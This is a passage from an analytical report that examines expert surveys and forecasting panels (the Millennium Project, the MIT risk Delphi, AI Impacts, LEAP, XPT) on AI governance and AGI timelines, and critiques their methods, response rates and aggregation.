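Most of the questionnaire was a list of 41 possible requirements for governing AGI, which participants rated out of 10. The most popular was that an AGI must not be able to disable its human-controlled off-switch, which 75% rated 9 or 10. The requirement closest to a treaty was compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI, which 57% rated 9 or 10. The Millennium Project does not report how many people rated each requirement, so the number of people behind the 57% is unknown. The question also assumed there would be a UN agency and asked what its design should include. A high rating means that a participant wanted compliance with the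 convention to be a requirement, but the ratings don't measure whether governments would agree to a convention or how long they would take.

The least popular requirement was to learn from how the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties are verified. Only 28% of the panel rated it 9 or 10, yet it comes first in the report's recommendations for the UN. It may well be good advice, but the panel's ratings give it little support.

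Participants also rated five models of global governance for effectiveness:

| Model | People rating it | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 179 | 51% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing UN and trade bodies | 184 | 47% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 45% | 25% |
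| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, under a treaty | 180 | 42% | 36% |
| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 190 | 41% | 26% |

The percentages for the top two models are each a point too high, because the organisers rounded the "high" and "very high" shares before adding them. From the raw counts, the leading model's combined share is 50.3%. The order means little, because so few people separate first place from last and anyone could join the panel. Two nearly opposite models, a UN agency and an AGI that nobody owns, scored almost the same. The only model with an explicit treaty, the one for chips, was the most divisive.

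Phase 2 included no questions about when AGI would arrive or how long a treaty would take. According to the report's summary, many experts think AGI could exist in three to five years, but that figure did not come from the panel. The invitation had also told participants that some experts thought AGI was possible within five years. As in Phase 1, a few people volunteered opinions about timing. One gave a 90% chance of a "singularity event" within six years, and another called all existing institutions "dangerously slow".

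It is also impossible to tell how far Phase 2 worked as a Delphi. Participants could return and edit their answers, but The Millennium Project does not report how many did, how many ratings changed or in which direction. If very few returned, Phase 2 was an ordinary opt-in survey that also collected comments. Either way, the comments are the most useful part. Several participants doubted that inspectors could check on AGI as they check on weapons, and one warned that compulsory registration would lead developers to work in secret.

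### The MIT study of AI risks

The MIT study by Saeri and colleagues was closer to the classic design. The organisers required at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy, although people who met that standard could nominate themselves. The 272 experts came from 37 countries. The panel rated 24 risks in September 2025. In October and November, members saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. Members rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it, so between 34 and 163 people rated the severity of each one.

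Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of choosing one level. An expert who puts 20 points on catastrophic harm and 80 on minor harm has a different worry from one who puts all 100 on the middle level, and a single answer would hide that difference.

For the ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible, the organisers decided in advance that consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% exactly on it. The experts often reached consensus on groups they considered extremely vulnerable, but seldom on those they considered moderately vulnerable. In the severity ratings, they still disagreed sharply after three rounds about how likely a catastrophe was, and reporting that disagreement makes the panel easier to trust than if it had reported only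 a median.

Experts could revise their ratings in both later rounds, but the main text gives no figures for how far the ratings moved. The size of the change is hard to guess because the organisers filled in each person's previous answers to save time, so keeping them was the easiest choice. Only 214 of the 272 experts finished all three rounds. If the people who drop out are the ones who disagree, a panel can look more united without anyone changing their mind.

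MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary page for general readers, also reads too much into the study on international governance. It credits the experts with the conclusion that some cross-border risks require international coordination. That conclusion may be right, but Saeri and colleagues inferred it themselves from the ratings of risk and responsibility. They write that they did not ask which measures would work or which ones anyone should adopt.

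### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions that have no single correct answer. It brings out the range of options and the arguments for each, and the organisers do not count it a failure if the panel stays divided. In *Governing rapid technological change*, published in December 2025, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used a Policy Delphi to study European AI policy. The experts had answered more than a year earlier, in the spring and summer of 2024.

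The organisers invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Only 12 took part in both, so the panel had 29 members, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups. The second round asked new questions. The organisers mentioned some general findings from the first round but did not return the answers for revision, and they acknowledge that this broke with established practice. By the usual definition, the study was closer to a pair of linked surveys than to a Delphi study, so the experiments on Delphi accuracy do not apply to it.

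The design revealed a gap between what participants wanted and what they expected, which a search for consensus might have missed. Ojanen and colleagues asked separately how desirable and how probable each development was. One item described robust global AI governance by the end of the decade, through multilateral treaties or international bodies such as the UN. Of those who answered, 86% considered this desirable or very desirable. Eight of the 22 thought it unlikely or very unlikely, eight chose the middle of the scale and six thought it likely or very likely. 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years.

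This item comes closer to a forecast of a treaty than anything in the Millennium Project's study, because it has a deadline. But it covers international bodies as well as treaties, and "likely" might mean 55% to one expert and 90% to another. Most of the experts answered before the EU's AI Act became law, and many of them doubted that the EU would enforce its rules. The result shows that informed Europeans disagreed about whether global governance could arrive by 2030, but 22 people answering once is too little data to estimate the probability.

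## When do surveys of AI researchers expect human-level AI?

None of the Delphi studies asked when AGI will arrive. The largest source of dates is the series of surveys that AI Impacts has run since 2016. In the latest wave, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will outdo people at every task (HLMI) by 2042, but did not give the same chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2098. Because these dates are 56 years apart, it matters how AI Impacts combines more than a thousand questionnaires into a single year.

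### Who answers, and what they see

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it drew them from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names for that wave, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 wave had a response rate of 17% but only 738 replies, because it went to half of the people who had published at the two conferences. The response rate fell to 10% in the December 2024 wave.

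The invitation described the subject vaguely to avoid disproportionately attracting people with strong views about AI's future. Before the main mailing in 2023, the organisers offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered $50 to everyone.

Respondents did not all see the same questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 774 about the automation of all occupations. The organisers also gave each person one of two answer formats at random:

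- **Fixed probabilities.** How many years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible?
- **Fixed years.** How likely is the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years? (For HLMI the last figure is 40, a mistake from an earlier wave that the organisers kept for consistency.)

This random assignment is the design's best feature. The groups differ only by chance, so if hundreds of people in one group give dates decades later than hundreds in another, the difference must come from the question they were asked.

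### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent's gamma curve starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers control how soon and how gradually it climbs, and a computer chooses the values that bring it closest to that person's three answers. If F₁(t) is the probability that the first respondent's curve gives for HLMI within t years, the combined forecast from n respondents is

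F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only two respondents. Mina expects HLMI soon, and Pavel expects it to take a long time. The table shows their answers in years from now and two ways of combining them.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| Pavel | 16 | 50 | 116 |
| Median of their two dates | 9.5 | 30 | 69.5 |
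| Average of their two curves | 5 | 20 | 89 |

With two people, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI is the midpoint of their two dates, which is 30 years away. The average curve reaches 50% in 20 years, when Mina's curve is at 85% and Pavel's is at 15%. If Pavel doubled the number of years in all his answers, the median would jump from 30 years to 55, but the average curve's date would move only from 20 to 26. Mina is nearly certain of HLMI within 26 years, so her curve alone brings the average to almost 50%, whatever Pavel thinks. The average curve can't reach 90% until Pavel's curve reaches at least 80%, so its 90% date is later than the median's.

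The real data follow the same pattern. In the 2023 wave, the average HLMI curve reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. When Adamczewski combined the curves by their median instead, the result started later and finished earlier, implying less uncertainty about the date. He prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. A plain average of the dates would be useless because, among respondents who gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years away and the mean was 1,310 years away.

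AI Impacts includes answers from people who think HLMI will never happen. In 2023 it recorded "never" as 100 million years, so these respondents' probability curves stay near zero and lower the average for every year of practical interest. The 2047 date therefore already accounts for the possibility that HLMI never arrives, unlike dates from surveys that drop such answers.

The gamma curve fits some answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot always pass through three points. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. The combined forecast barely changed, however, when Adamczewski used curves that passed exactly through all three points.

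### The dates since 2016

The first three rows below come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all questions were the same across the first three waves.

| Year of survey | Even odds of HLMI | Years away | Even odds of automating all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 |
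| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date as 2059 and later revised it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning, so a one-year difference is not meaningful. The date stayed about the same between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months.

The most likely reason for the 13-year shift is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two waves. The new venues do not explain it, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full 2023 sample. A different mix of nationalities could not easily explain it either. Grace and colleagues reported in the preprint that 2023 respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if every respondent had done so, the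 date would have moved by less than 13 years.

The forecasts for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both waves, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average change was only one year. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their forecasts had less room to move. Still, a researcher who had just learned that AI was progressing faster than expected should have moved up their forecast for laundry-folding robots as well as for HLMI. Perhaps ChatGPT changed respondents' expectations about the distant future more than their views about particular abilities.

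Every wave of the survey predates the AI systems of 2026, and the expected date has moved earlier with each wave. The same survey today would probably give a date before 2042, but how much earlier is a guess.

A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues does not belong in the table because they reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts points out. Listing their date between those from 2016 and 2022 would make the effect of the new definition look like a shift in researchers' opinions. They contacted 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 took part, a higher response rate than in any AI Impacts wave since.

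### Why "all tasks" comes 69 years before "all occupations"

The combined forecast in 2023 was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. The two definitions use the same standard for machines, and both exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

The forecasts are also inconsistent, because they imply that machines will be able to do every task before they can do every occupation. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do the surgeon's job too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap cannot be explained by optimists answering one question and pessimists the other.

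The two questions may describe the same event, with the wording alone producing the gap. If so, researchers have no settled date in mind and make one up from whatever the question brings to mind. Adamczewski treats the questions as two versions of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. His preferred median method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. I would not put much faith in the 2073 date, because the only reason for equal weights is convenience. If one of the wordings misleads people, including its answers makes the forecast worse. His figures for disagreement are more useful. The middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60% by 2048.

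Another possible explanation is that respondents thought the questions asked about different things. While testing the survey, Grace and colleagues came to suspect that some people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may imagine hospitals replacing their surgeons, despite instructions to ignore adoption. If so, 2047 is the more relevant date for advocates of an AGI treaty, who want rules in place before the capability exists.

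The surrounding questions differ as well. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. That could explain part of the gap, but respondents would have to expect a very long disruption for it to explain all 69 years. The lead-in to the occupations question looks more important. Respondents first forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all occupations. The jobs they named were most often in computing and mathematics, their own field. AI Impacts could test this effect by giving a random half of the HLMI respondents the same lead-in.

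Some evidence suggests that the HLMI date is the better guide to what researchers believe. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked respondents how far their own areas of AI had come towards human level since they started working in them. Projecting that progress forward at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93 years for all occupations. Grace and colleagues also note that other forecasts based on judgement were closer to the HLMI date, including a 2023 median of 2039 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. This is weaker support, because those forecasters were mostly answering questions about AGI, not about every occupation.

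The 2116 date is also a poor summary of the answers behind it. Adamczewski found that the probabilities people gave for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near 100%, so few people in either group would defend a date that averages the two.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations. The sample is small, but it suggests why the survey is known mainly for its HLMI date.

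### Asking for years or for probabilities

The answer format also affects forecasts, even for the same milestone. In the 2023 survey, the combined HLMI forecast reached 50% in 2040 (after 17 years) among respondents who named years, and in 2057 (after 34 years) among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight, and Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate. The 17-year gap between the two groups' forecasts is nearly as long as the 20 years that Glenn allowed for a treaty.

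The difference is even larger for occupations. When AI Impacts asked when full automation would be 50% likely, the median answer was 70 years away. When it asked how likely full automation was within 10, 20 and 50 years, the median answers were 0%, 2% and 10%.

A possible explanation is that the fixed-probability format makes people assume the milestone will happen. To name a year by which it has a 90% chance of happening, they must imagine a world where it almost certainly has. If they are instead asked for a probability for each of three fixed years, they can give a low number each time and never say when it will happen.

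The shift towards earlier dates is more robust than the dates themselves. Even the 2023 question format that produced the later forecast gave 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

Respondents also seem unaware of how widely they differ. AI Impacts asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% answered "a lot", and 44% answered "not much". Yet among people who estimated when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, 15% said in 7 years or less and another 15% said in 50 years or more.

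### The people who did not reply

The survey's response rate was 15%, so its results could be badly wrong about AI researchers in general if those who didn't respond think differently. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none that would change the results much. Most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates. Over 90% of the participants who saw any given question answered it, so few seem to have skipped questions they disliked. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which is evidence that most respondents were not enthusiasts or campaigners.

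These checks are useful, but they don't measure what the 85% who did not reply believe. Professors and students might reply at the same rate even if, within each group, the people most impressed by AI reply more often. Suppose respondents give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and nonrespondents would have given 30%. The average for everyone invited would then be 33%, and we couldn't detect the difference by comparing the groups.

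The 7.6% figure also means that more than nine in ten respondents had not thought extensively about the question for which the survey is best known. Some answered carelessly. About 7% gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible because the chance that something has happened by a given year can't be lower for a later year. The organisers discarded those answers.

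Another bias would remain even if everyone replied. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. People who think AI is a dead end seldom make a career of it. The shortage of staff from the frontier companies may bias the results in the other direction, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

### How the short-term forecasts have fared

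Nobody can check the HLMI date yet, but the survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, some of which AI may already have done. The combined forecasts in 2023 gave AI at least a 50% chance of doing 33 of them within ten years. Those expected by 2028 included building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a famous artist, and fine-tuning a language model without help.

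The six slowest tasks, with the number of years until even odds, were:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12);
- replicating a high-quality machine learning paper (12);
- wiring a new house (17);
- researching and writing such a paper (19);
- proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish (22);
- solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27).

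AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than the survey forecast. In July 2024, nine months after the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI has warned that the others could contain errors. If even one of the theorems is good enough for a top journal, AI reached that milestone about 19 years before the forecast's even-odds date of 2045.

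Respondents also seem to have misjudged the order in which AI would reach milestones. They expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem.

The forecast that AI would automate programming tasks early was more accurate. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) commonly described tools that multiplied their productivity. One expected future systems to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, but to make the researcher five times faster. These accounts fit the forecast, but they don't test any particular milestone.

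It is easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. The survey counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. A successful demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried. A list of tasks achieved sooner than forecast will therefore tend to make researchers look too cautious, though some of their other forecasts may have been too early. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, respondents to the later survey gave later dates for 15.

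The theorem forecast was still badly wrong about the kind of difficult intellectual work people associate with AGI. This makes me think 2042 is more likely to be too late than too early for a system that only has to match people at most cognitive work. HLMI also requires machines that can wire a house, and progress in mathematics is weak evidence of progress on that.

### The poll from October 2026

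*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is probably the Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October. The subject matches, and Playtech reports that almost 40% of respondents to that poll wanted a slowdown, so the rest of the majority would have wanted a stop.

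In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, more than a decade before the HLMI date from AI Impacts. Only 3.9% thought AGI was impossible.

Researchers may well have changed their minds since December 2024, but the poll is weak evidence of how much. Its definition of AGI is far easier to meet than the definition of HLMI. Respondents chose a range of years and gave no probabilities, so someone who chose "within two years" might have been nearly certain or only slightly inclined toward that answer. The poll also had 103 volunteers, so replacing a handful of them could have moved the median into another range.

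Of the respondents, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought it already existed or would within five years, so at least 18% must have given both answers. The two answers seem to conflict, but these respondents may expect the breakthrough soon or believe it has already happened. Some may not have compared their answers.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has also asked how quickly AI would improve after HLMI, a question close to Glenn's worry that AGI would improve too quickly for regulators to catch up. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Grace and colleagues also asked about the argument that if AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years,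 and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

Based on these answers, a treaty that arrived a couple of years after HLMI would probably still matter, but the 10% is a large risk to take. The median answers about what HLMI will do have hardly changed since 2016, although the expected date for its arrival has moved a long way.

Newer sources suggest that AI might start speeding up its own development before it reaches human level. The researchers in the 2026 interview study expected AI to take over AI research gradually, first by helping with programming and later by running whole research cycles alone. They disagreed widely about when this would lead to an intelligence explosion and how fast it would be.

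In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% said AI can already improve itself with little human involvement and 22.3% said AGI exists, so at least a few respondents must think self-improvement came first. Glenn's 2026 slides give the opposite order, with early AGI arriving before AGI that can rewrite its own code. If those respondents are right, a treaty meant to take effect before AI starts improving itself would have to come before AGI, and it may already be too late.

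## What do repeated panels expect, and how accurate have they been?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, whereas AI Impacts invites a new set of researchers for each wave. In spring 2026, the experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median date of 2050 for a demanding form of AGI, assuming it arrives this century. The institute also compares its forecasts with outcomes, and its forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

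### Who is on the panel

LEAP began in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of its first three surveys: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Another 60 members are superforecasters, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. About 1,400 members of the American public also take part. The institute describes the surveys as monthly, although the eighth closed eleven months after LEAP began.

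The institute wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. It listed heavily cited AI researchers, researchers who wrote top-rated conference papers, leading economists, staff at companies that build frontier models and researchers at think tanks. It also invited people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Invitees could recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. LEAP has written rules about who qualifies but looks for prominent people, so it is partly a sampled survey and partly a leader panel.

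Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the main lists completed a survey, about 7%, and among industry staff the figure was 3.5%. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. The institute weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. As with AI Impacts, though, unrecorded differences between respondents and those invited could still bias the answers.

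LEAP's members put more work into their answers than most survey respondents. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. The institute pays more for accurate forecasts, and its scoring rule gives people the highest expected pay when they report what they believe. This incentive only works for questions that resolve soon enough for the institute to pay them.

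In the first three waves, computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts. This is evidence against the idea that people inside AI companies have information that would lead others to forecast earlier dates, but only mild evidence, because just 20 of the company staff worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

### What a second answer adds

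Suppose half of a survey's respondents are enthusiasts who rate AI's future impact at 9 out of 10, and half are sceptics who rate it at 7. The average is 8. If enthusiasts make up 60% of respondents to the next survey, the average rises to 8.2, even though nobody has changed their mind.

LEAP recorded a rise of exactly that size among its experts, and a change of sample cannot explain it because the comparison covers only people who answered both times. In the first wave and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. It used forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among the 264 repeat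 participants, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Matching the answers also shows changes that don't appear in the averages. Over nine months, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some of these changes are probably noise, from people who would give a different answer on a different day. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeating the questions may help to separate noise from real updating, and to identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

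People drop out of a fixed panel, and those who stay may be the ones most interested in AI. Those who stay will also gradually become less like the colleagues they were chosen to represent, because they spend most of an hour every month forecasting AI.

### The AGI question of spring 2026

The institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

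- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. It is harder to meet than most definitions of AGI, because a system that beat nine in ten lawyers, accountants and programmers but not nine in ten architects would fail. A footnote in the announcement summarises the definition differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

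Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, assuming that this happens, the year in which they expected it. The median expert gave an 80% probability and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and a date of 2047.

The dates are conditional, so they leave out the 20% chance that a majority never agrees before 2100. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% puts it back:

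| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

An expert with these views gives AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Linear interpolation between the points puts the date by which she gives it an overall 50% chance at about 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also 40%. These figures are approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different people.

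The 26 years between 2039 and 2065 measure how unsure a typical expert is and leave out disagreement between experts, so they probably make the panel look more united than it is. Across the questions in LEAP's first three waves, disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation and each forecaster's own uncertainty for 49%. If the AGI answers divide in the same way, the middle half of the combined forecast covers roughly 37 years. That is a rough guess, since the division could easily be different for AGI.

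Respondents were also predicting when experts would agree that AGI had arrived. If AGI arrives in 2045 and the experts argue about it for three years, the right answer is 2048. The capability itself would come somewhat earlier, and that date matters more for a treaty. The institute planned LEAP as a three-year project, so nobody is likely to poll its members in 2048, and respondents had to imagine what such a panel would say.

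### The question about slow, moderate and rapid progress

In LEAP's first wave, the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP's members would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

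These are the shares that the institute at first reported as probabilities. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why they are not. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. If it does not, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. Her answer depends on which question she hears:

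| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What is the chance that progress will be rapid? | 23% |
| What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice? | 23% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 36% |

The last figure is the probability-weighted average of the two possibilities, 23% of 90 plus 77% of 20. It is also her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises forecasts by the square of their error. LEAP asked only the last question.

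The same arithmetic works in reverse. If an expert with those expectations about her colleagues answers that 23% of them will choose "rapid", she must give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. An expert who trusts the panel to be unanimous and right would give the same answer if she thought the chance was 23%. Some respondents also misread the question, which came with three and a half pages of scenario descriptions. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, has said that he misread it himself. The published average mixes these readings in unknown proportions, so it is of little use as a probability of rapid progress.

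The institute corrected its report but defended the design, because people can count the panel's votes even if they still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid". titotal accepted this but wanted the institute to ask for the plain probability as well, which would have taken one extra question and avoided the dispute. The institute also fairly pointed out that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

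The critic who first spotted the error also objected that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters at the time did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Respondents who saw that scenario labelled "slow" may have taken it as the least they should expect. Its assumptions about software now look modest, though. In METR's tests in spring 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

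The choice of panel matters too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, but with a separate group of experts, just over half of them economists. Their median expert gave the rapid scenario 10%, compared with 20% from LEAP's experts in early 2026. The larger number of economists does not explain the gap, because the economists in the two groups also gave 10% and 20%, respectively. Timing may explain part of it, because most of Karger and Kuusela's survey took place some months earlier. Surveying the same people again can show whether they have changed their minds, but not whether another equally qualified group would have agreed with them.

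The 2026 AGI question avoids the worst of the problem because it calls for an actual probability, the chance that a majority will agree.

### The record of the 2022 tournament

The institute has a longer record from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and earned rewards for both accuracy and persuading one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

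The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
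| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One event happening after being given a 25% chance doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, but all four results went in the same direction. If they had been independent, the chance of seeing all four would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because better language models helped with every one, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Even so, the superforecasters gave the Olympiad result alone a chance of about 1 in 43.

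The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but that may not mean they understood it better. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. One possible explanation is that experts are optimistic about technology in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

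The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well over all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula. This is a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one member's view, and to compare both with a trend.

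The tournament also produced dates for AGI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote them up with the institute, reports several versions:

- **A ruling by Nick Bostrom.** Would the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists? Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050. All experts together gave 3% and 45.5%.
- **A list of tests.** When would one system pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews and quickly learn a classic Atari game? The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.
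- **Replacing human labour.** Would cheap AI be able to substitute fully for human labour, or transform the world just as profoundly, by 2070? In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave 13% and experts 25%.

Superforecasters thought AGI was less likely by 2070 under one definition than by 2050 under another. The groups were also small, with at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answering the Bostrom question.

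Superforecasters are no longer more cautious than experts about when AGI will arrive. In 2022 their date for passing the tests was 14 years later than the experts'. On LEAP in 2026 their AGI date is three years earlier than the experts', and they expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while the experts expect this in 2030. The definitions and many of the panelists are different, so the comparison can't show how much any individual's forecast changed.

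### How LEAP's own forecasts are turning out

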